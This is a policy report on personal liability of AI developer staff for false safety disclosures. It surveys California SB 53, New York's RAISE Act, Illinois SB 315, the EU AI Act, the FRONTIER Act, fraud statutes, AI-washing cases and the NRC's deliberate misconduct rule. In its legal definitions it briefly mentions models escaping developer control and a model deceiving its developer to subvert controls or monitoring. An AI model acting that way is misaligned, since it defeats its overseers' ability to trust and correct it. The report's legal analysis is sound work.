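# Personal Accountability of AI Company Staff for Misstating Safety Practices

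## What AI developers must say about safety, and who answers for it now

Companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models publish documents about the risks those models might pose and the precautions the companies take. In the United States they did so voluntarily until California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. That law made several of the documents compulsory and banned false statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies, and the European Union's AI Act imposes related duties. These laws penalize the company for violations, not the executive who approved a false statement or the employee who drafted it.

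People disagree about whether that should change. One proposal is that executives should sign for the accuracy of their companies' safety claims. Another is that any employee who deliberately misleads a regulator or the public should be personally punished. Both have precedents in older industries. The US nuclear regulator can ban a worker from the industry for deliberate misconduct, the heads of listed American companies sign their financial reports, and British financial regulators hold named senior managers to account for failures in their own areas.

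In this report, a safety disclosure is any statement about risk or safety practice that a developer makes to a regulator, an auditor, investors or the public. A misstatement is a safety disclosure that is false, or misleading because of what it leaves out. A misstatement is material if it is important enough to influence the decision of someone relying on it.

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident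 must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime (such as murder or theft) that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A false claim about a chatbot's political bias would therefore fall outside these laws, even if it mattered to customers.

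### The four documents

A developer's safety framework sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the Californian law, lists ten matters that a large frontier developer's framework must describe. They include the thresholds for judging a model dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risk from models used only inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

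California lets each AI developer set its own thresholds and safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. Whether a company's later claim to have followed its rules is true therefore depends on what it wrote.

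When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. Companies usually put this material in a longer document called a system card or model card, which the law accepts. Because the law allows summaries, readers outside the company see conclusions and selected results but seldom the tests themselves.

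The confidential risk summary covers models that the company uses internally, including models it has not released. In California, a large frontier developer sends one to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the legislature made them confidential, according to the Assembly committee. Journalists and rival laboratories cannot check the summaries, so their accuracy depends on the developer and a small number of officials.

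An incident report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Qualifying events include theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

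The statutes place these duties on the developer and let the company decide who does the writing, and practice varies. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff prepare reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them, and the company's leadership decides whether to release the model. A sentence in a system card can pass through the engineers who ran a test, the staff who summarised it, lawyers, and an executive with the final say. Any of them might introduce an error, and each might honestly believe someone else had checked.

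Regulators receive the confidential material, while customers, researchers, journalists and investors read the public documents, as do lawyers looking for contradictions. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that courts may compare what they tell investors with the records they file under the new AI laws. Their example is a lawsuit over Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. A Cruise car struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet, but the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued both companies and several executives. The court compared the public account with the regulatory record, and in March 2025 it let key claims proceed. General fraud law can therefore already apply to individuals, at least where investors have lost money.

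### What the laws forbid, and who pays

California bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their safety frameworks. As worded, both bans extend beyond the documents the law requires, so they would cover a blog post or a chief executive's interview as well as a system card. While narrowing the bill, the legislature added a good-faith exception for statements that were both honest and reasonable in the circumstances.

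New York and Illinois adopted the same two-part ban and the same exception. The table sets the three state laws beside the EU's.

| Law | Statements covered | Maximum penalty | Who pays | Individuals it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Any material misstatement about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developer | None as liable |
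| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force 1 January 2027 | The same, plus false information in the developer's registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for uncorrected registration data | Large frontier developer | Three contact persons |
| Illinois SB 315, in force 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | The same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The developer | Contact persons; the lead outside auditor |
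| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in answer to a formal request from the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Provider of the model | None as liable |

California bars every frontier developer from making misstatements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would break the law by lying about the model's catastrophic risk, but would owe nothing under that clause. The New York text has the same gap.

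New York's law comes closest to naming people. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement must give a first, second and third point of contact, but their only stated responsibility is to receive inquiries from government. The daily fine for uncorrected false information falls on "the entity". The bill defines "person" to include an individual, and a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, so in theory a very rich individual could qualify. An employee who runs a training job for a company almost certainly does not, since the duties to publish a framework and register plainly belong to the business.

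Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the Act's maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Illinois's law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts as the third of its type after California's and New York's, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Under the text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has made senior staff responsible for carrying out the rules and given them real authority. The lead auditor must then sign the report and certify its results. The provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents require no equivalent signature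 from anyone at the developer. The only person who must vouch for the company's compliance is therefore an outsider who works from materials the company supplies. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law's penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The attorneys general of California and New York also enforce their states' penalties, which in New York are up to $1 million and $3 million. New York also has a daily fine of $1,000, which the new office in its Department of Financial Services can levy directly after notice and a hearing.

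An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would at one stage have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. This requirement appears in the April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no similar requirement.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act has no general ban on false public statements about catastrophic risk, but it penalises a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties or gives the Commission misleading information in response to a formal request. A provider based outside the EU must appoint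 a representative inside it, which may be a company, but the fine for the provider's breach falls on the provider. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, while the maximum for a violation in California is $1 million whatever the company's size.

### The White House Accord

The main federal instrument is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

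The accord describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three.

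After meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board is softer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carried the Reuters account, each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

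The accord creates no new regulatory requirement and states no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Chief executives signed it, which none of the state laws requires. But they signed a promise about what their companies would do, and breaking a promise is different from making a false statement of fact. The legal risk would come from later statements. If a frontier developer announced that its controls against catastrophic risk were working when they were not, California's ban could apply to the announcement even though no law required the controls.

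### States of mind and kinds of sanction

Any rule that punishes individuals has to specify what the person must have known. Suppose a transparency report states that an outside laboratory tested the released version of a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but the laboratory tested an earlier version. The report's claim is false in every row below, and only the writer's state of mind changes.

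| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent error | The person was wrong despite taking reasonable care | The writer checked the test log, but a software fault had recorded the wrong version number |
| Negligence | The person failed to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken | The writer never looked at the version number, though a competent colleague would have |
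| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a serious risk that the statement was false | A tester warned that the versions might differ, and the writer published without checking |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the statement was false | The writer had read the laboratory's letter naming the earlier version |
| Wilfulness | The person acted deliberately and, in most US criminal statutes, knew that the conduct was unlawful | The writer had read the letter, knew that the law banned false safety statements, and published anyway |

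American courts interpret "wilful" differently from one statute to another, and in some civil cases it includes recklessness. In nuclear regulation, "deliberate misconduct" means an intentional act or omission that the person knows would cause a violation or breach a requirement, while "careless disregard" is close to recklessness.

The sanctions differ in what they take from the person and in how much the authorities must prove. A civil penalty is money that a court or agency orders a wrongdoer to pay without a criminal conviction, as when California's Attorney General sues a developer for $1 million over a false system card. Debarment bars a person from a regulated activity for a set time. For example, a regulator might bar an engineer who falsified test results from safety work at any frontier developer for three years. Criminal prosecution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and can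 end in prison. A federal prosecutor might charge an executive who knowingly lied to a government agency about a security breach. An employer may be able to reimburse an employee's financial penalty, but the employee must serve a ban or prison sentence personally.

### Four positions

Four answers to the question of personal accountability draw on these materials:

- The state should penalise the company for misstatements and leave individuals to the general law of fraud.
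- A regulator should be able to sanction anyone, from a test engineer to the chief executive, who deliberately misleads it or the public about safety.
- A named executive should certify that each important safety disclosure is accurate and should answer personally for a false certificate.
- Senior managers who had the power to prevent a misstatement should answer for it even when nobody can prove that they knew of it.

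## The case for penalising the company and leaving individuals to general fraud law

Supporters of the present arrangement can agree that lying about catastrophic risk is serious. They argue that the developer is the right party to punish for a false safety disclosure, that prosecutors already have laws to use against a person who lies on purpose, and that new personal liability would mostly frighten honest people.

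### Why the company should pay

An AI company decides which tests to run, how long they may take, who edits the results and when to publish. In the earlier example, the claim about a biological-weapons test might have become false because managers changed the model in the final week and left no time to repeat the test. In that case, the company, not its engineers, chose the schedule and earned the revenue from releasing on time, and only the company can plan the next release differently. A fine gives it a reason to do so. It can then discipline the staff responsible, using its knowledge of who did what, which a prosecutor might need years to assemble.

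The science is also unsettled. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported considerable disagreement among experts about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the evidence is still thin. An accountant who approves a revenue figure can point to a detailed rulebook, but a safety evaluator who writes that a model gives "no significant help" to a would-be weapon-maker has chosen the test, the comparison and the meaning of "significant". An equally competent colleague might have chosen differently, so an honest judgment could look like a lie after an accident.

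Fear of that outcome could make disclosures worse. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and it encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice. Staff who worry about prosecution can therefore lawfully disclose less. A long system card full of failed tests and admitted doubts could shrink to a few paragraphs that the lawyers consider safe. This argument is much stronger against a rule that punishes carelessness than against one limited to deliberate lies, which in principle would not apply to honest evaluators. Even so, an investigation is expensive and frightening for someone it eventually clears.

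Supporters also point out that lying about AI is already illegal in many settings. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies on this risk, write that anti-fraud and consumer protection laws punish false statements about AI. They cite the consultancy Cornerstone Research, which counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. The count includes every kind of AI-related investor suit, so it is weak evidence that anyone polices safety claims in particular.

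### How legislators chose it

California's lawmakers moved towards this position under pressure. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. By September 2025 the legislature had made many concessions, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes to the opposition. The legislature dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also added the good-faith exception to the ban on false statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

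The argument about honest error justifies the exception but not the lower maximum fine, which helps a company that lied on purpose as much as one that was careless. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is now 0.2% of that revenue, compared with the 2% it would have been under the earlier figure. If the law penalises only the company, the fine has to be large enough for the company to notice, and the lower maximum makes that less likely.

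A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), follows the same approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

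Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report about any subject the report must cover, or knowingly convey a false impression of such a subject. Like California's law, the bill excuses statements that were both honest and reasonable.

The word "knowingly" makes the federal ban considerably weaker than California's. In California, a developer can break the law with an honest but unreasonable statement, for instance if nobody looked at the test log, but the federal bill would not cover that mistake. The federal good-faith exception therefore seems almost redundant, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith. The federal ban also applies only to the transparency report, so it would not cover a false blog post or interview. It is stricter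 in one respect, because the inaccuracy need not be material. A developer that knowingly gave the wrong release date would technically be in breach.

The federal fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a false report left online for 30 days as a continuing violation, the maximum fine would be $30 million. This penalty applies to every frontier developer, whereas California and New York fine only large ones. A large developer that put false information in its federal registration would owe $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a frontier developer as an "entity", and the only person who must sign anything about the developer's compliance is an outside auditor or assessor.

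The sponsors were willing to threaten prison for other violations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and wilfully violating such an order would be a crime, but breaking the transparency rules would bring only civil penalties. According to the same summary, the bill would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, including those in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but would preserve laws of general application. If Congress passed the bill in this form, a narrower federal ban would replace the broad state ones, and general fraud law would remain the only way to hold individuals liable.

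LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced, and listed no later action as of 9 September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing models.

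### The general laws that reach individuals

The federal false-statements statute, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, covers lies to the federal government. A prosecutor must prove all of the following:

- the person made a false statement, used a false document, or concealed a fact by a trick or scheme;
- the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced an official decision;
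- the person acted knowingly and wilfully;
- the matter was within the jurisdiction of the federal government.

The maximum penalty in most cases is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The statement doesn't have to be under oath, the official doesn't have to have believed it, and nobody has to have lost money. The statute applies equally to a chief executive and a junior engineer. If the writer in the earlier example had read the laboratory's letter and then repeated the false claim in an email to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements, Section 1001 would probably apply, even though no law required the email.

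Securities fraud law protects investors. Its main provision, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, prohibits a material misstatement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling a security. The person must have intended to deceive, though most courts also accept recklessness. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss, but the SEC does not have to. Criminal convictions require wilfulness and carry up to 20 years in prison. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones.

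Someone who only drafted the false sentence may escape some of this liability. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever had ultimate authority over it, which at a developer will usually be the company or a senior executive. But in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the court held that a person who knowingly sends out someone else's false statement with intent to deceive can be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme. The SEC can also pursue people who knowingly or recklessly help another person's fraud.

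Stricter rules apply when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, signed by its chief executive, its senior finance officers and a majority of its directors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a buyer can sue every signatory and every director if the statement contained a material falsehood, or a misleading omission, when it took effect. The buyer must be able to trace the shares to that registration but does not have to prove that anybody lied. Directors and officers, but not the company, can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Damages are based on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, and defendants can subtract any part of the fall that had another cause.

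Section 11 is awkward for the company-only position. Its supporters argue that staff should not be penalised for honest mistakes in an unsettled science, but they rely on existing law that already makes signatories liable for honest mistakes if they failed to check. If a registration statement included a false account of safety testing, the executives who signed it could owe investors money even if they did not know the account was false. This seems hard to reconcile with the view that honest but careless executives should face no penalty when they mislead regulators.

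The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mainly protects customers. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An individual is liable for the company's deception if they took part in it directly or had authority to control it. To recover money from that person, the FTC has generally had to show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected the deception and avoided finding out. Its usual remedy is an order to stop the deception. It generally cannot fine a first offender for deception alone, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it has had to take slower routes to get refunds for consumers.

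### Founders who lied about their AI

Prosecutors have used these laws against people who exaggerated what their AI could do. Kubient, an advertising technology company, sold shares to the public in 2020 partly on the promise of an AI tool for detecting fraudulent advertising traffic. Its chief executive, Paul Roberts, had the company report about $1.3 million in revenue for running the tool on a customer's data. Kubient had not done the work, and employees faked reports of the results. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024, and in 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The SEC also sued the company's former finance chief and the former head of its audit committee.

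In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The SEC filed a parallel civil case. Saniger had raised more than $40 million from investors by telling them that AI completed purchases on the app without human help. According to the indictment, the rate of automation was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

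The FTC has also sued individuals. In September 2024 it sued Ascend Ecom and the two men who ran it, alleging that they had taken at least $25 million from consumers by promising that AI tools would help them earn money from online shops.

These cases support part of the argument. Kubient's fake test reports are close to what a dishonest developer might do with a safety evaluation, and general fraud law was enough to send the chief executive to prison. Nate was a private start-up, so its case shows that staying off the stock market does not protect a founder who lies to investors. But in each case someone had handed over money because of the lie, and none of the cases concerned catastrophic risk.

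### Where general law runs out

What these laws cover depends heavily on where a false statement appears. The table shows the claim about the biological-weapons test in six settings, on the assumption that the person responsible knew it was false.

| Where the claim appears | Law that could reach the individual | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a federal agency | Section 1001 | Proving that the person acted wilfully |
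| Presentation to investors | Securities fraud, wire fraud | The claim must matter to the investment |
| Registration statement for a share offering | Section 11, securities fraud | Section 11 does not reach a drafter who neither signs nor sits on the board |
| Advertisement | FTC Act | The claim must matter to customers, and a first offence usually brings no fine |
| Confidential summary sent to California | Possibly a state filing offence | Section 1001 requires a federal matter |
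| Transparency report on the company's website | Possibly none | Nobody may have bought anything because of it |

The last row is the most serious gap, because the transparency report is the main document that the new laws require developers to publish. Researchers, journalists and legislators read it, but they don't buy anything based on it. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, securities fraud requires a connection to the sale of a security, and the FTC must show that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft letters may not care which version of the model a laboratory tested for its ability to help with pathogens. An executive could therefore lie in a transparency report to avoid new regulation, and the company would pay the fine, which in California is at most $1 million.

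The gap is narrower for a listed company such as Google or Meta, because investors trade its shares every day and any public statement might influence them. Private developers are harder to hold liable. They do not file annual reports with the SEC, and they usually raise money in negotiated rounds from a few investors. Those investors can sue if the developer lied to them, but each would normally have to prove that they relied on the statement. Buyers of listed shares can often avoid this because the law presumes that the market price reflected the statement.

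Section 1001 may not cover lies to the state regulators who receive the confidential risk summaries. Federal courts have applied it to lies told to state agencies that were spending federal money or enforcing federal standards, but SB 53 is purely a state scheme. State criminal law may cover some of these lies. New York makes it a felony, with up to four years in prison, to file a written document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement and intending to defraud the state. That could cover a false registration or incident report under the RAISE Act. California makes it an offence to knowingly file a false "instrument" with a public office, but it is uncertain whether a confidential risk summary would count as one.

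The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap without mentioning employees. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new federal official, so a person who knowingly and wilfully lied in them could face prosecution under section 1001. That section would apply less clearly to transparency reports, which a developer would publish on its own website and would have to send to the Under Secretary only in certain cases, such as when it had redacted the public version. Prosecutors could argue that a report required by federal law is a federal matter wherever it appears, but the defence would surely contest that.

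All these laws also depend on somebody discovering the lie. Investors who lose money have a reason to investigate, but nobody has a comparable reason to check a safety claim that has not yet led to harm. Employees are the people most likely to reveal that such a claim is false. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation. The forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* complains that the federal bill has none of the whistleblower protections in the broader draft it came from. A company could therefore fire an employee for sending a report to the Under Secretary.

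Supporters of the company-only approach could accept all this and propose modest changes. States could copy section 1001 for lies told to the offices that receive safety reports, and legislatures could raise the fines on companies. Neither change would cover an individual who lied only to the public. A law that did would have to survive the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours, and the main opinion objected that the law applied whether or not the liar stood to gain. A ban limited to material lies in legally required documents would be easier to defend. But supporting one means accepting that individuals should answer for deliberate lies about safety even when no investor or customer loses money.

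## The case for sanctioning anyone who deliberately misleads, as nuclear regulation does

Since 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been able to act against individuals who deliberately give false safety information, whether or not anyone lost money. The NRC licenses the country's power reactors and many of the hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms that use radioactive material. Its deliberate misconduct rule applies to technicians, suppliers and company presidents alike. The company has a separate duty to give accurate information, which it can breach even if no one lied. People who want the same design for AI would hold developers to a strict standard of accuracy but sanction individuals only for deliberately misleading.

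### The rule, clause by clause

The rule appears in several parts of the NRC's regulations. The version for power reactors is section 50.5 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Deliberate misconduct*, 1998). It covers licence holders and applicants, and their employees. It also covers contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and consultants, and their employees, if they knowingly provide goods or services related to the licensed activity. The same two prohibitions apply at every rank, from a chief executive to a contractor's junior technician.

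The misconduct clause bars a person from deliberate misconduct that causes the company to violate an NRC rule, an order or a term of its licence, or that would have done so if nobody had detected it. A worker who fakes an inspection is therefore liable even if a supervisor notices in time to prevent the violation.

The information clause bars a person from deliberately submitting information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate "in some respect material to the NRC". It applies even if the person gave the information only to the company or to one of its contractors. Junior staff seldom write to a regulator, and a test result usually passes through several people before it reaches one. The clause still covers the person who falsified the result, even if everyone who passed it on believed it.

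Under the misconduct clause, an act or omission is deliberate if it is intentional and the person knows either that it would put the company in violation of NRC requirements or that it breaches a requirement, procedure, instruction, contract, purchase order or policy of the company or its contractors. A worker who intentionally skips a step, knowing that the plant's procedures require it, has therefore acted deliberately even without knowing which federal regulation the step serves. Under the information clause, the test is whether the person knows the information is incomplete or wrong.

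Section 50.9 requires a company that holds or applies for a license to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. The same standard applies to the records that the regulations require it to keep. A company that reports a wrong figure through an honest mistake is still in breach, although intent affects how serious the NRC considers the breach. According to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* (1998), its enforcement policy is not to cite a company for a statement that was accurate when made but that new information or technical advances later showed to be wrong.

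The NRC enforced both duties in a case at the Edwin I. Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. A senior radiation protection technician had falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys, which the plant needed to protect its workers. In August 2024, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024*, the agency cited the plant's operator under section 50.9 for keeping inaccurate records, and also for failing to carry out adequate surveys. On the same day it cited an individual under section 50.5, apparently the same technician. The NRC found that he had copied figures from earlier surveys and presented them as new, without entering the areas he claimed to have measured. Neither the company nor the technician paid a fine.

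### Why the NRC wanted power over individuals

Before 1991 the NRC could generally act against an unlicensed worker only through the company, by fining the licensee or ordering it to remove the person from licensed work at that site. The agency's 1990 proposal, which an NRC lawyer later sent to a colleague (Evans, 2002, *Background Information*), described the problems with this. A worker dismissed for falsifying records could take a job at another plant, often without the NRC or the new employer knowing about the earlier conduct. Former employers were reluctant to warn anyone, partly for fear of being sued. Contractors and suppliers had also caused licensees to break the rules, and the NRC had no direct way to deal with them.

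AI companies have a similar problem. A handful of developers compete for the same specialists, and a company that dismisses someone for faking an evaluation has little reason to announce it. Fining the company does not stop that person from running evaluations for a competitor the following month.

The rule the NRC proposed in 1990 would have covered "willful" misconduct, which included careless disregard as well as deliberate violations. The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) recounts how the Commission narrowed the rule after commenters objected that personal liability for careless disregard would discourage people from working in the nuclear industry. The final rule of August 1991 limited liability to deliberate misconduct and deliberately false information. The Commission expected it to cover roughly the same conduct as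 the criminal law.

Supporters of company-only penalties for AI make much the same objection on behalf of honest evaluators. The NRC responded by removing careless people from the rule on individuals and leaving their employers to deal with them. It kept careless disregard as a reason to treat a company's violation more severely. This protects conscientious staff, but someone who strongly suspects that a figure is false and passes it on unchecked may escape personal sanction. In 2014 the NRC proposed covering people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, but the current text still requires actual knowledge.

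### The extension to people without licences

The 1991 rule applied to licensees, their contractors and the employees of both, but not to companies still applying for a licence or to holders of NRC certificates for products such as spent-fuel casks. A certificate holder who had won approval with falsified data could escape individual action because no "licensee" had broken a rule. In 1998 the NRC extended the rule to applicants, to holders of several kinds of certificate and approval, and to their employees and contractors. The agency reasoned that false information is dangerous whether it is submitted before or after approval.

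The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, opposed the extension. It accepted that deliberate misinformation could seriously endanger the public, but argued that Congress had given the NRC only limited power over people without licences. It also argued that section 1001, the federal false-statements statute, was already a sufficient deterrent. Supporters of the company-only position on AI make almost the same arguments. The NRC replied that section 1001 punishes false statements but not the other misconduct that the rule covers, such as deliberately defeating a safety procedure. It added that an agency is more likely to use civil sanctions than criminal ones because they are less drastic.

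The second reply is the stronger one for AI. A conviction under section 1001 requires a prosecutor willing to bring a case and proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the NRC needs to show only that the misconduct was more likely than not. A federal prosecutor with limited time may well decline to charge an engineer who changed a version number in a test report, but a regulator could still bar that engineer from safety testing for a year.

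The institute also complained that the information clause allows the NRC to punish someone even when no company has broken a rule. The NRC agreed that it does but saw no problem with this, because it considered a person who knowingly supplies false safety information a danger in nuclear work whether or not a violation followed.

One utility, whose staff sometimes sent the NRC preliminary figures before a meeting, feared that the agency would later treat an early error as a lie. The NRC replied that providing incomplete information is not deliberate misconduct if the sender admits it is incomplete, gives it in good faith, bases it on the best evidence available and corrects it later. AI developers often publish test results under similar conditions, sometimes while the model is still changing in the final days before release. Under the NRC's approach, an evaluator who labels a result as preliminary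 is much safer from sanction than one who hides that it is preliminary.

The NRC has since repeated the rule, almost unchanged, in Part 53, its newest licensing framework, which it designed to accommodate many kinds of reactor. The version in eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* also covers people who hold or seek approval for a standard reactor design. The agency has therefore kept the same basic model for 35 years, even for technologies the original drafters did not have in mind.

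### Sanctions, and how often the NRC uses them

The mildest formal sanction is a notice of violation, a public document naming the person and the rule they broke. The NRC can also impose civil penalties in some cases and refer suspected crimes to the Department of Justice. Its most distinctive power is to issue orders restricting someone's work. An order may ban a person from NRC-licensed activities for a fixed period. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) notes that a ban may also be permanent. Milder orders let the person keep working under conditions such as retraining or telling future employers about the order. Under the 1990 proposal, the agency would also send every reactor operator a twice-yearly list of the people under such orders.

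If the misconduct was wilful, an order can take effect before the person has a hearing. The Commission acknowledged in 1992 that people might lose their jobs while contesting an order, but it put public safety first. A person can ask for an early decision, generally within 15 days, on whether the order should wait for the hearing.

In 2024 the NRC took 73 "escalated" enforcement actions, its term for the more serious ones, 14 of them against individuals. It describes 13 of the 14 publicly and generally leaves security cases out of its published summaries. The descriptions show that fewer than a third of the 14 were based on the deliberate misconduct rule.

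| Basis of the action against an individual, 2024 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misconduct rule | 4 | One three-year ban, three notices |
| Conditions of a reactor operator's personal licence only | 8 | Notices |
| Licensing rules for radioactive material | 1 | Notice |
| Not described publicly | 1 | Notice |

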